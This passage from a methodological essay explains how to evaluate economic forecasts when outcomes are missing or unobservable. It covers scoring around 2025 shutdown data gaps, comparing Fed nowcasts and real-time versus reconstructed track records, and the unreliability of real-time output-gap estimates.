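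The substitute assumes that survey employment and payroll employment grow at the same rate, but payroll records leave out the self-employed. Most imputation methods also assume that people who did not respond resemble those who did, after allowing for known differences. The ONS has since begun to test this by linking survey records to tax records. In *Building a clearer picture of the labour market by integrating survey and administrative data*, McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026) describe early findings on how employment affects who responds. They consider the work too preliminary for official statistics and continue to advise users to consult tax data when judging changes in employment.

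For a forecast made in November 2023, a real-time dataset should contain the experimental figures and no new survey figures. If a later download has survey values for those months, a pseudo out-of-sample test that uses them gives the model information that the ONS was withholding at the time.

### Scoring a forecast when the outcome does not exist

An evaluator with monthly inflation forecasts for October and November 2025 has no official outcome for either month. Dropping both is simple, and costs little in a long sample. The alternative is to combine the forecasts and score them against the two-month change, which does exist. If a model predicted 0.3 percent for October and 0.2 for November, its two-month forecast is

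$$1.003\times1.002-1\approx0.5\text{ percent}$$

and its error is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 point.

A two-month error should not go into an average of monthly errors unchanged. If a model's monthly errors are uncorrelated and each has variance s², the two-month error has variance 2s², so halving the squared error puts it on the monthly scale. If the model tends to miss in the same direction two months running, even half the squared error will be too large, so it is safer to report the two-month result separately as well.

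Splitting the two-month change of 0.2 point evenly and scoring each month's forecast against 0.1 unfairly favors smooth forecasts. Suppose one model predicted 0.3 and −0.1, and another predicted 0.1 and 0.1. Both were right about the two months together, and nobody knows which was right about October. The even split gives the first model two errors of 0.2 point and the second no errors.

More generally, suppose the evaluator's information about the missing outcome has a mean m and a variance s². The expected squared error of a forecast f made without that information is then

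$$E\big[(y-f)^2\big]=(m-f)^2+s^2$$

The variance adds the same amount to every model's score, so it cannot change the ranking, but the choice of m can. If an evaluator used the Cleveland Fed's October estimate as the outcome, the Cleveland Fed's model would have zero error. If the evaluator has to use an imputed outcome, it should come from a source independent of all the competing models.

The two-month change of 0.2 percent is probably 0.1 to 0.2 point too low because it includes the frozen rents. For forecasts that extend far enough ahead, evaluators can avoid this problem by using the seven-month change from September 2025 to April 2026, when the rent index had caught up. For monthly forecasts of April 2026, the outcome is too high because it includes a double step in rents that does not reflect inflation in that month.

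Similar substitutes work for the 12-month rate in October 2026. BLS has published indexes for September 2025, November 2025 and October 2026, so an evaluator can score a forecast of the 13-month or 11-month change if the model's monthly path is available. For unemployment, the change from September to November 2025 can replace the two monthly changes, with the larger margin of error that BLS reports. A forecast of the October 2025 unemployment rate has no substitute, because the rates for two months do not add up to anything BLS observed in November. The evaluator has to leave that forecast out for every model.

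## Evaluating nowcasts of the current quarter

GDP growth for the current quarter is a missing observation too. Nowcasting models estimate it from monthly data, and the institutions that run them publish a new estimate whenever important figures come out, which can mean about twenty nowcasts for one quarter. An evaluator has to measure how accurate the nowcasts were at each stage and check whether they were made at the time or reconstructed later.

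### From monthly series to quarterly growth

Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, developed a method on which both the New York Fed and the Atlanta Fed later drew. They used about 200 monthly US series, which agencies publish in 35 separate releases, and proceeded in three steps:

1. Drop the latest months until every series has a value. Calculate two factors from this complete panel, and estimate how each series depends on the factors and how the factors change from month to month.
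2. Put the latest months back and apply the Kalman filter to the whole ragged panel. The model treats a missing figure as one with infinite measurement error, so the filter gives it no weight.
3. Regress past quarterly GDP growth on the factors, and apply the coefficients to the factors for the current quarter.

Each new figure changes the nowcast only to the extent that it differs from the model's prediction. Take a model with one factor, let β be the coefficient of GDP growth on that factor, and suppose the filter raises the factor by k for each unit of surprise. If the model predicted x̂ and the agency published x, the nowcast changes by

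$$\hat y_{\text{new}}-\hat y_{\text{old}}=\beta k\,(x-\hat x)$$

The weight of the release is βk. A strong figure can lower the nowcast if the model had predicted an even stronger one.

The New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (May 24, 2019) shows this calculation for a larger factor model. In one week, the nowcast of second-quarter GDP growth fell from 1.79 to 1.41 percent at an annual rate. The predictions and published figures below are monthly changes in percent, and the impacts are in percentage points of GDP growth.

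| April figure | Predicted | Published | Weight | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New home sales | −2.39 | −6.92 | 0.009 | −0.043 |
| Durable goods orders | −0.49 | −2.11 | 0.019 | −0.031 |
| Durable goods shipments | 0.36 | −1.56 | 0.117 | −0.226 |
| Manufacturers' unfilled orders | 0.32 | −0.06 | −0.020 | 0.008 |
| Durable goods inventories | 0.30 | 0.44 | −0.219 | −0.030 |
| Revisions to earlier data | – | – | – | −0.057 |

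Shipments were 1.92 points lower than predicted, which accounts for more than half of the fall in the nowcast. Revisions to earlier figures account for another 15 percent. A test on revised data cannot reproduce the effect of these revisions, because the data already include them.

The weights also depend on the month of the quarter. April retail sales had a weight of 0.232 in the second-quarter nowcast, while March retail sales had a weight of 0.076 in the first-quarter nowcast. One reason is that growth in April raises the level of spending in all three months of its quarter, while growth in March raises it only in the last month.

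### Building GDP from its components

The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow instead forecasts 13 components of GDP and adds them up with BEA's formulas. It uses a factor model only to predict monthly figures that agencies have not yet published. Higgins (2025), in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times*, works through the forecast of business investment in structures for the third quarter of 2025. GDPNow predicted annualized changes of −5.6 percent for most structures, −6.8 percent for oil and gas wells, and −67.5 percent for mining. Weighting these by their shares of spending (91, 8 and 1 percent) gives −6.3 percent. A second forecast, which used only past quarterly data on the components of GDP, was −1.7 percent. The model combined the two:

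$$0.875\times(-6.3)+0.125\times(-1.7)\approx-5.7$$

Higgins gets −5.8 from unrounded figures. The weight on the monthly data had been only 21 percent at the end of July, when few figures for the quarter were available.

The same news can push the New York Fed's and Atlanta Fed's nowcasts in opposite directions. In early September 2025, a trade report showed a surge in imports. The New York Fed's nowcast rose slightly, because imports usually rise when the economy is strong. In the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow, the contribution of net exports fell by more than 0.4 percentage point, because the national accounts subtract imports when calculating GDP. Stronger consumption and equipment investment offset the fall and left GDPNow at 3.0 percent.

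A nowcast that imitates BEA's methods works less well when BEA departs from its usual source data. Imports of medicines surged in early 2025, and BEA adjusted the official inventory figures for March to account for the surge. GDPNow did not include this adjustment, and its June estimate of the first-quarter rise in inventories was $97 billion, compared with the $160 billion BEA published.

### Accuracy as the release approaches

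Nowcasts should become more accurate as data accumulate, so a single average over all of them means little. Let T be the date of the first GDP release for quarter q, and let ŷ be the latest nowcast available h days before that date. The error at that distance is then

$$\text{RMSFE}(h)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\big[y_q-\hat y_q(T_q-h)\big]^2}$$

Giannone and colleagues made this kind of calculation for 1995–2004, release by release, with a forecast of constant growth as the benchmark. Their model was less accurate than the benchmark in the first month of the quarter and became more accurate only after the employment report early in the second month. Its mean squared error was then 0.91 times the benchmark's, compared with 0.94 times for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, taken at about the same time. These ratios correspond to RMSFEs about 5 and 3 percent lower than the benchmark's.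 For the following quarter, both the model and the survey were less accurate than the benchmark.

The model's small lead over the survey is weak evidence for the model, because it used data downloaded in March 2005, while the survey's forecasters had only the figures available at the time. Giannone and colleagues call their test "pseudo" real-time for this reason. When they replaced revised GDP with real-time GDP, the results did not change qualitatively.

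The order of the releases also affects which series appear useful. The largest gain in the model's estimated precision came from a group of releases that included the Philadelphia Fed's business survey, the first source with information on the current month. Industrial production added almost nothing because it was published after other series had provided most of the same information. If two series always moved together, only the one published first would improve the nowcast. An evaluation that uses the wrong release dates can therefore attribute an improvement to the wrong series.

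Giannone and colleagues assumed that the same 15 groups of releases arrive in the same order every month, which is reasonable in normal times. The 2025 shutdown broke that pattern. GDPNow's estimate for the third quarter was 3.8 percent on October 1. BEA would normally have published its advance estimate about four weeks later, but its first figure came after 83 days. Nowcasts for the fourth quarter ran for only 58 days, from December 23 to February 19, instead of about 90, according to the Atlanta Fed's release calendar. Grouping nowcasts by days before the release would mix these nowcasts with others based on very different amounts of data. Higgins avoids this problem by also grouping errors by the latest report the model had used, such as the first trade report for a given month.

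Nowcasts and professional forecasts should be compared as of about the same date. The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow and Then* (2016) used a *Wall Street Journal* survey published about two weeks before the advance GDP estimate. It compared the survey with the GDPNow value available by the 12th of the same month, not with the final one. The Atlanta Fed does not consider GDPNow's record compelling evidence that the model is more accurate than professional forecasters. Domenico Giannone, then at the New York Fed, made a slightly stronger claim in an interview with that bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics. He said that nowcasting techniques do at least as well as institutional and private forecasts, and without the herding found in some human judgment.

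### Published and reconstructed track records

A forecast published before the outcome is the best evidence because nobody can alter it afterward. The Atlanta Fed has published GDPNow online since July 2014. It had stored the model's forecasts since August 2011, and it includes these unpublished ones in its averages. FRED's *Table Data* (2026) combines the unpublished and published forecasts in one series. The New York Fed published its nowcast from April 2016 until September 2021, when it suspended publication because of the pandemic's effect on the data. Liberty Street Economics later announced a new model.

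A longer record of nowcasts requires reconstructing the data that were available at the time. Liberty Street Economics' *Just Released* (2019) describes how New York Fed economists did this for every weekday since November 23, 2001. They re-estimated the model each quarter and produced nowcasts for 2002 to 2015. This is real-time evaluation in the strict sense, but the model dates from 2015. The economists argue that this caused little bias, because they kept the model simple and chose series that markets had followed for years.

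That defense is weaker for the bank's second model. In *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023) used old data vintages to reconstruct the model's nowcasts from the second quarter of 2006 onward. The model has a "COVID" factor that is active only from March to September 2020, and the reconstruction introduces it on April 1, 2020. No forecaster could have known on that date that the model would need such a factor, or when to switch it off.

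The third kind of record comes from pseudo real-time tests on revised data, such as Giannone and colleagues' test for 1995–2004 and the Atlanta Fed's back-test of GDPNow for 2000–2013.

### Error figures by kind of record

The table gives errors for GDPNow's last nowcast before the first GDP release, in percentage points at an annual rate. The figures for 2011–2016 come from MishTalk's *Conversations with New York and Atlanta Fed Senior Economists*, a blog post that relays the bank's reply. The figures up to 2022 come from an older version of the Atlanta Fed's page.

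| GDPNow record | Quarters | Mean absolute error | RMSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-test on revised data | Q1 2000–Q4 2013 | – | 1.15 |
| Forecasts made at the time | Q3 2011–Q1 2016 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Forecasts made at the time | Q3 2011–Q3 2022 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| Forecasts made at the time | Q3 2011–Q2 2025 | 0.77 | 1.17 |

Up to 2016, GDPNow's real-time forecasts had a smaller error than its back-test. This gap cannot measure the effect of data revisions, because the two records cover different periods. The back-test includes the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, while the 19 quarters of real-time forecasts, from 2011 to early 2016, contain no recession.

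Almuzara and colleagues give mean squared errors for the New York Fed's models, measured against the advance estimate. The next table shows the square roots of these errors. All the figures come from reconstructions.

| New York Fed model | Quarters | Two months before | One month before | One day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Q2 2006–Q4 2019 | 1.48 | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| Second model | Q2 2006–Q4 2019 | 1.48 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
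| Second model | Q4 2020–Q1 2023 | 2.83 | 2.55 | 2.77 |

Before the pandemic, the second model was better only for nowcasts made just before the release. After the pandemic, its final nowcasts were less accurate than those made a month earlier, although ten quarters are too few to conclude that the later data reduced accuracy.

Scoring the second model against the third GDP estimate instead raises its final pre-pandemic error from 1.14 to 1.45. The choice of estimate can matter far more for a single quarter. For the fourth quarter of 2008, the first model's reconstructed nowcast of −3.6 percent almost exactly matched the advance estimate, but BEA later put the fall in GDP at 8.4 percent, which makes the error 4.8 percentage points. That quarter alone would add 0.4 to the mean squared error over 56 quarters.

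These figures can't be used to rank the two banks' models, because GDPNow's averages come from forecasts made at the time, while the New York Fed's come from reconstructions that begin five years earlier and include the 2007–2009 recession. A fair comparison would use both banks' published nowcasts for the same quarters and dates.

### How a few quarters dominate the average

The New York Fed's totals leave out the second and third quarters of 2020. Almuzara and colleagues list the final nowcast for every quarter from 2020 on, so readers can add those two quarters back.

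| Quarters included, second model | RMSFE, one day before |
|---|---|
| Q2 2006–Q4 2019 | 1.14 |
| Q2 2006–Q1 2023, without Q2 and Q3 2020 | 1.64 |
| Q2 2006–Q1 2023, all quarters | 1.95 |

In the third quarter of 2020, the model predicted growth of 24.9 percent, and BEA's advance estimate was 33.1 percent. That miss accounts for about a quarter of the total squared error over 17 years, and the 13 quarters from 2020 onward, including this one, account for more than 70 percent. Even with the two worst quarters left out, a single quarter can still have a large effect on the results. The first quarter of 2022, with a nowcast of 4.1 percent and an advance estimate of −1.4 percent, accounts for almost two-fifths of the squared error in the "post-pandemic" row.

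Evaluating only the final nowcast can also miss extreme errors earlier in the quarter. For the second quarter of 2020, the last nowcast was −36.4 percent and the advance estimate was −32.9 percent. But in early May, after the employment figures for April, the reconstructed nowcast had fallen to −143.1 percent, even though GDP cannot shrink at an annual rate of more than 100 percent. The model's stated uncertainty was also far too low. By the end of the quarter, its 68 percent range was 2.8 points wide, and the outcome was 3.5 points from its center.

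The GDPNow averages can be split by period in a similar way, because the squared errors of N quarters with an RMSFE of R add up to NR². The total is about 13 for the 19 quarters to early 2016 and about 67 for the 45 quarters to the third quarter of 2022, so the RMSFE for the 26 quarters in between was about 1.4. For the next 11 quarters it was about 0.9. A reader who sees only the current average of 1.17 would overstate the typical error in recent years and understate the error in a crisis. Reporting the median absolute error, and separate figures for recessions and the pandemic, would describe the errors more accurately.

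### When the model changes

The Atlanta Fed changes GDPNow only after the advance estimate, so all the nowcasts for one quarter come from the same version, but the long-run averages mix many versions. The Atlanta Fed (2017) ran an old and a new version side by side. For the third quarter of 2017, the old version gave 2.5 percent and the new one 2.3 percent. For the fourth quarter, the old version's first nowcast was 3.0 percent and the new one's was 2.9 percent.

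The bank had made the changes to improve the forecasts of the components, but the new version's total for the third quarter was less accurate. In the old version, an overestimate of inventories had partly canceled underestimates of exports, government spending and business investment. The new version also underestimated inventories, so the errors no longer offset each other. One quarter is little evidence about which version is better, but the example shows why an evaluator should score the components as well as the total.

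The Atlanta Fed says it last modified GDPNow on October 30, 2026, one day after the advance estimate for the third quarter. In August its page still dated the latest changes to December 23, 2025, according to a copy in InsuranceNewsNet's *Latest Third-Quarter GDP Growth Estimate 4.6 Percent* (2026). On November 25, the current version's estimate of growth in the fourth quarter of 2026 was 2.9 percent. BEA has not yet published a figure for that quarter, so this version has no track record yet. The errors of earlier versions are still the best guide to its accuracy, as long as the changes were as small as those of 2017.

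A bank can also publish two versions of a nowcast at once. Gold imports distorted the trade data in early 2025, and the Atlanta Fed introduced a "gold-adjusted" GDPNow partway through forecasting the first quarter. The standard version's final error for that quarter was its largest since 2020, and the adjusted version's error was smaller. An evaluator who chooses the more accurate version after seeing the outcome is using hindsight. It is safer to keep the standard version, which ran from the start, in the record and report the adjusted version separately.

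The New York Fed's second model differed much more from its first. It added changing volatility, a slow-moving trend in growth and a correction for outliers, and it uses data back to 1985 instead of only the latest 15 years. It also dropped capacity utilization, which moves almost exactly with industrial production. On one day in May 2019, those two series had lowered the first model's nowcast by 0.30 and 0.25 percentage points. The published errors of 2016–2021 therefore come from a model that the bank no longer runs.

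### Revised inputs and machine learning

To measure how much accuracy comes from revised inputs, a researcher has to run the same model for the same quarters on both revised and real-time data. Agyekum and Obese found little difference between the two for inflation forecasts, but all of their forecasts were for three or more months ahead. Pfarrhofer found larger errors in real time at one month ahead, but that comparison combined the effects of revisions and missing values.

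The New York Fed's updates provide indirect evidence of how data revisions affect GDP nowcasts. Almuzara and colleagues calculate that revisions caused 11 percent of the second model's total movement in 2014–2016 and 9 percent in 2017–2019. The share fell to 5 percent in 2021–2022, but only because the nowcast moved more than five times as much as before. These shares suggest that revisions matter less than the arrival of new figures. However, they measure movement rather than accuracy, so they don't show how much revised data would have reduced the errors.

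Machine-learning studies often use the New York Fed's nowcast as a benchmark. Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas (2020), in *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions with an Application to Nowcasting*, added text from the financial press to the usual data, and their nowcasts of US growth were at least as good as the New York Fed's. Hindsight in the design of the new method can bias such a comparison, as it can with the reconstructed records.

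*Nowcasting using regression on signatures* (2023) compares its new method with two benchmarks, the New York Fed's published nowcasts and a version of the bank's factor model rebuilt from public data. The rebuilt model uses the same data as the new method, but it lacks some of the bank's proprietary series and may be weaker than the original. The new method beat both, with errors up to 21 percent lower, which is more convincing than beating either one alone.

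Real-time data can also make a new data source look better. *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025) tests news data for nowcasting euro-area growth, using 64 conventional series and vintages from January 2015. Some of the official series arrive up to three months late, while news is available immediately. A test that ended every series in the same month would remove this advantage and understate the value of news.

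Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, avoided reconstruction by collecting nowcasts before each official release. For six months, four language models with web search produced hourly nowcasts of 16 US indicators. The best, GPT-5, tied with the Bloomberg consensus of professional economists on the main score, which measures how well the nowcasts account for share-price moves around each announcement. The tie therefore does not mean that the errors were equal. When the researchers kept a model running for five days after a release, its estimates jumped to the published value, so a careless back-test of such a system would measure its ability to look up published figures.

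A live test of a language model's nowcasts would cover only about two first releases of GDP in six months. It would need ten years to match the 40 quarters in the study by Giannone and colleagues, and few developers keep a model in service that long.

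## Quantities that are never observed, such as the output gap

An evaluator can score a nowcast of GDP once the statistical agency publishes its figure, but nobody publishes the true output gap. The gap is the percentage difference between actual output and potential output, the level an economy can sustain. Central banks watch it because output above potential tends to push inflation up, and output below potential means spare capacity.

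The natural rate of unemployment (the rate consistent with stable inflation) and trend inflation (the rate left once temporary price movements fade) also can't be observed. Economists use substitutes, such as the Cleveland Fed's median CPI for trend inflation and, in Agyekum and Obese's Phillips curve, the five-year average of unemployment for the natural rate. Later data improve such estimates, but the "final" value is still an estimate, and another method would give a different one.

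### Why the latest quarter is the hardest to estimate

Many methods fit a smooth trend to output and treat the difference between output and the trend as the gap. A two-sided filter estimates the trend in a quarter from data before and after it, while a one-sided filter uses only data up to that quarter. For the latest quarter every filter is one-sided, because no later data exist.

Take a filter that fits a straight line through five quarters of output. In the middle quarter, the height of the line is the plain average of the five values, each with a weight of 0.2. In the last quarter, the weights are −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose output was 100, 101, 102, 103 and then 106. The estimated trend in quarter 5 is

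$$-0.2\times100+0\times101+0.2\times102+0.4\times103+0.6\times106=105.2$$

so the gap is 0.8. Two quarters later, quarter 5 is in the middle of the window and the filter can use the plain average.

| What happens next | Quarter 6 | Quarter 7 | Trend in quarter 5 | Gap in quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | – | – | 105.2 | 0.8 |
| Output falls back | 105 | 106 | 104.4 | 1.6 |
| Fast growth continues | 109 | 112 | 106.4 | −0.4 |

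The estimated gap doubles or changes sign even though no agency has revised any figure. In quarter 5, nobody can tell whether the jump to 106 is a brief boom or the start of faster growth.

The most popular trend filter, named after Robert Hodrick and Edward Prescott (HP), has the same problem. It chooses the trend g that minimizes

$$\sum_t (y_t-g_t)^2+\lambda\sum_t\big[(g_t-g_{t-1})-(g_{t-1}-g_{t-2})\big]^2$$

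where y is the logarithm of output. The first sum penalizes distance from the data and the second penalizes changes in the trend's slope. Economists usually set λ to 1600 for quarterly data.

*Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (Hamilton, 2016) applies the filter to US share prices. The two-sided trend is almost flat through the 2000s, so the crash of 2008 looks temporary. The one-sided trend, found by rerunning the filter on the data up to each quarter and keeping the last value, falls during the recession. An observer in early 2009, who did not know that prices would recover, would have judged much of the fall to be permanent.

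### Separating data revisions from hindsight

A gap estimate can therefore change for several reasons at once. Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, separated them for eight methods and US output from 1966 to 1997. They took old vintages from the Philadelphia Fed's archive and used data from early 2000 as the final vintage. They calculated up to four gaps for each quarter:

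1. **Real-time.** Estimate the trend on each vintage as it stood, and keep only the gap for its last quarter.
2. **Quasi-real.** Do the same with the 2000 data, cut off at each quarter in turn. This is a pseudo out-of-sample design.
3. **Quasi-final.** Estimate the model's coefficients on all the 2000 data, but calculate each quarter's gap only from data up to that quarter.
4. **Final.** Use all the 2000 data for both the coefficients and the gaps.

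The quasi-final gap exists only for unobserved-components models, which give the trend and the cycle an equation each and estimate the coefficients before calculating the gap. For these models, the total revision splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{final}-\text{real-time}=\underbrace{(\text{quasi-real}-\text{real-time})}_{\text{data revisions}}+\underbrace{(\text{quasi-final}-\text{quasi-real})}_{\text{new coefficients}}+\underbrace{(\text{final}-\text{quasi-final})}_{\text{later data}}$$

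The table gives the root mean square of each part in percentage points. For the first four methods, the later-data column also includes any effect of re-estimating the trend.

| Method | Standard deviation of final gap | Total revision | Data revisions | New coefficients | Later data | Sign of gap changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP filter | 1.65 | 1.83 | 0.66 | – | 1.60 | 41% |
| Linear trend | 3.87 | 5.12 | 1.44 | – | 4.34 | 49% |
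| Linear trend, break in 1973 | 2.58 | 1.78 | 1.10 | – | 1.51 | 22% |
| Quadratic trend | 2.72 | 2.91 | 1.06 | – | 2.63 | 35% |
| Watson | 2.37 | 2.78 | 1.19 | 1.68 | 1.03 | 42% |
| Kuttner (Watson plus inflation) | 3.63 | 3.97 | 1.14 | 2.82 | 0.60 | 49% |
| Harvey-Clark | 2.17 | 1.82 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 1.44 | 34% |
| Gerlach-Smets (Harvey-Clark plus inflation) | 1.95 | 2.17 | 2.05 | 2.09 | 1.02 | 41% |

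For six of the eight methods, the typical revision to the estimated gap was larger than the standard deviation of the gap. Revisions to the output data were usually a minor cause. If the first published output figures had all been correct, the typical revision to the HP gap would have fallen only from 1.83 to 1.60 points.

The Gerlach-Smets model is an exception because its data-revision component is almost as large as the total revision. Its coefficients were very unstable and were estimated on different data in the real-time and quasi-real versions, so a modest change in the output figures could produce a very different estimate of the gap.

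The linear trend did worst because US growth slowed during the period. A straight line through the early data was too steep, which made potential output too high and the gap too low, by 4.8 points on average. At the bottom of the 1975 recession, the real-time estimate showed a deep slump, but the final estimate puts output roughly at potential.

Adding inflation to a model made the revisions larger in both cases, because the extra coefficients were hard to estimate, even though inflation should help to locate potential output. The revisions were also persistent, with a correlation between 0.80 and 0.96 from one quarter to the next, so a central bank that misjudged the gap would usually have kept misjudging it for years. Around business-cycle peaks, the real-time estimates from all eight methods were too low, seven of them by more than 1.5 percentage points on average.

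These results come from mechanical methods applied to US data. An OECD working paper, *The Usefulness of Output Gaps for Policy Analysis*, finds instead that revisions to gaps come mainly from revisions to actual rather than potential GDP. Its estimates include projections, so errors in forecasting GDP may explain some of the difference from the US results. ECB economists Seco Justo and Szörfi (2023) also find that data revisions play a significant role. Among the international institutions they compared, the European Commission revised its gap estimates least and the OECD revised them most.

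### Forecasting inflation with the gap

Evaluators can observe inflation, so they can check whether a gap estimate helps to predict it. Orphanides and van Norden (2004), in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, forecast US consumer price inflation over four quarters from past inflation and one of 12 gap measures. They compared these forecasts with two benchmarks, one using past inflation alone and the other adding output growth.

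The next table converts their mean squared errors for 1969–2002 into RMSFEs, in percentage points. They fixed the number of lags with hindsight for the first column of results and chose it again each quarter for the other two.

| Predictor added to past inflation | Fixed lags, final data | Updated lags, final data | Updated lags, real-time data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Output growth | 2.09 | 2.23 | 2.04 |
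| Linear trend gap | 1.95 | 2.09 | 2.31 |
| HP gap | 2.07 | 2.36 | 2.22 |
| Band-pass gap | 2.09 | 2.24 | 2.08 |
| Kuttner gap | 1.92 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| Gerlach-Smets gap | 1.91 | 2.06 | 2.25 |

With final data and fixed lags, inflation forecasts that used any of the 12 output gap estimates were more accurate than forecasts that used past inflation alone. In real time, this was still true for 11 of the 12, but none were as accurate as forecasts that used output growth, which a forecaster can calculate without estimating potential output.

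Gap revisions caused only part of the deterioration. Averaged over the 12 measures, updating the lags raised the mean squared error by 16 percent, and switching to real-time gaps raised it by a further 7 percent. The switch raised the Kuttner gap's mean squared error by 25 percent but lowered the error for four other measures, including the HP gap.

Look-ahead bias can explain why the Kuttner and Gerlach-Smets output gaps at first seemed to predict inflation so well. Both models estimate the gap partly from inflation, so their final estimates of the 1974 gap reflect inflation in 1975, which the forecast is supposed to predict.

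After 1983, when inflation was lower and steadier, only the band-pass gap gave more accurate real-time inflation forecasts than past inflation alone. The band-pass filter keeps movements in output that last between 6 and 32 quarters. Orphanides and van Norden extended the output series with forecasts before applying the filter, a common remedy for the end-of-sample problem. However, the gain in accuracy depended on the forecast horizon, and they recommend using output growth instead.

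### The Federal Reserve staff's estimates

Before each meeting on interest rates, the Federal Reserve's staff estimate the output gap by combining several models with their own judgment. Their estimates were poor in the 1980s, but Edge and Rudd (2012), in *Real-Time Properties of the Federal Reserve's Output Gap*, found a large improvement for 1996–2006. The revisions from the real-time estimates to the staff's December 2006 figures had a standard deviation of 0.71 percentage point, compared with 1.50 points for the gap itself. Most purely statistical methods did not improve over the same years, which suggests that the staff's judgment or their pooling of models helped.

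The staff's real-time gaps also forecast inflation as well as their final gaps did. Four quarters ahead, the RMSFE was 0.48 percentage point with the real-time gap and 0.47 with the final one. An autoregression had an RMSFE of 0.53, but the comparison favors the gap models because Edge and Rudd gave them the actual future path of import prices.

Quast and Wolters (2023), in *The Federal Reserve's Output Gap*, objected that the improvement depends on which later estimate is treated as final. They compared the same kind of real-time estimates with staff figures from different dates.

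| Period | Estimate treated as final | Standard deviation of revisions | Ratio to standard deviation of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1992 | November 1994 | 1.63 | 0.66 |
| 1980–1992 | December 2016 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| 1994–2006 | October 2008 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 1994–2006 | December 2016 | 1.33 | 0.93 |

Most of the change for 1994–2006 came in March 2012, when the staff lowered their estimate of potential output in the years before the financial crisis. That raised the estimated gap as far back as 2001. The real-time gaps still improved in one respect in the later comparison. They were more than 2 points too low on average in 1980–1992, but this bias had almost disappeared in 1994–2006.

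It is unclear whether the 2012 estimate for 2005 is better than the one from 2008. By 2012 the staff had learned from the crisis, but fitting a smooth trend through a deep recession can also distort estimates for the years before it. Quast and Wolters suggest using the first substantially revised estimate after the next recession, which reflects the lessons of that recession but excludes later revisions to estimates for the distant past. They also report a ratio of only 0.38 for 2007–2014, but this may rise too, because their final estimate dates from just two years after the period ended.

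### Hamilton's filter and its critics

Hamilton proposed replacing the HP filter with a regression that uses only past data:

$$y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1y_{t-8}+\beta_2y_{t-9}+\beta_3y_{t-10}+\beta_4y_{t-11}+v_t$$

The trend is what the regression would have predicted two years earlier, and the gap is the residual v. If output follows a random walk with steady average growth, the gap is growth over the past two years minus average two-year growth. For example, if output grew by 3 percent over two years and the average is 5 percent, the gap is −2 percent. Data for later quarters can change the estimated gap only by changing the regression coefficients.

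Hamilton also argued that the HP filter creates cycles that are not in the data. When the filter is applied to a random walk, whose changes are unpredictable, the resulting gap moves in smooth, predictable waves. When he estimated the smoothing parameter λ from common macroeconomic series instead of assuming 1600, he got values around 1 or lower.

Hamilton's regression filter produces more stable estimates of the output gap than the HP filter. For 1994–2006, Quast and Wolters found that the ratio of the standard deviation of revisions to that of the gap was about 0.45 with Hamilton's filter and more than 1.0 with the HP filter.

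Moura (2022), in *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, a comment on Hamilton, argues that Hamilton's filter also creates its own patterns. For a random walk, Hamilton gaps j quarters apart have a correlation of (8 − j)/8 for j up to 8, so gaps in neighboring quarters have a correlation of 0.875 even though the underlying changes are uncorrelated. For share prices and consumption, the Hamilton gaps were more persistent than the HP gaps. The two-year horizon is also arbitrary, and a one-year horizon would halve the variance of a random walk's gap.

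For estimating potential output, Moura's most serious objection to Hamilton's filter is that its trend follows the data two years late. Estimated potential output would therefore rise during most recessions and fall once the recovery had begun. Moura also cites a simulation study by Hodrick in which Hamilton's filter did better than the HP filter for simple models of the economy but worse for complex ones.

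Recent comparisons have not established which method is best. Kumar (2026), in *The Output Gap*, applied eight methods to US data from 1980 onward. The average gap differed by almost four percentage points between methods, and some of the gaps were negatively correlated with each other. Real-time and final estimates from Hamilton-type filters again agreed relatively well.

Martinez, Schibuola and Beckworth (2026), in *The Reliability of the Nominal GDP Expectations Gap*, subtract the average of professional forecasters' earlier projections from nominal GDP (output at current prices), which avoids having to estimate potential output. They find that revisions to this gap are two to three times smaller than revisions to other measures, and that it significantly improves real-time inflation forecasts since the pandemic. The smaller revisions are expected, because old survey forecasts never change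 and only the GDP figures can be revised. But the gap measures how far GDP is from what forecasters expected, rather than from potential output. If forecasters correctly predict a long slump, the gap will be close to zero even while many people are out of work. The inflation result is also weak evidence of how well the gap will forecast the next large rise in inflation, because there has been only one since the pandemic.

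### What an evaluator can score

Without an outcome, an evaluator can still test a gap estimate in three ways, but a poor estimate can pass any one of them.

| Test | What to calculate | How a poor estimate can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Size of revisions relative to the variation in the final gap | It responds to the wrong things, but consistently |
| Stated uncertainty | Share of later estimates that fall inside the original range | Its ranges are too wide to be useful |
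| Forecasts of an observed series | RMSFE with and without the real-time gap | It merely repeats information in output growth |

Stability gives only a lower bound on the error. If the final estimate makes good use of all the data, its remaining error is unrelated to the revision, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{real-time error})=\mathrm{Var}(\text{revision})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{final error})$$

The Harvey-Clark model gives a rough estimate of the second term. With coefficients estimated on the full sample, its one-sided estimates had an average standard error of 2.32 points, and later data typically revised them by 1.44 points. That leaves an error of √(2.32² − 1.44²) ≈ 1.8 points in the final gap, which has a standard deviation of only 2.17 points. The 95 percent range around the final gap included zero in almost every quarter from 1966 to 1997.

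*Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates* argues for judging the whole range of a model's estimates instead of the central estimate alone, because a large revision is less of a failure if the model's stated uncertainty allowed for it. In Orphanides and van Norden's results, the Harvey-Clark model passes this test, with a typical revision of 1.82 points and a stated standard error of 1.75. The Kuttner model fails badly, because its typical revision of 3.98 points is about three times its stated standard error of 1.32.

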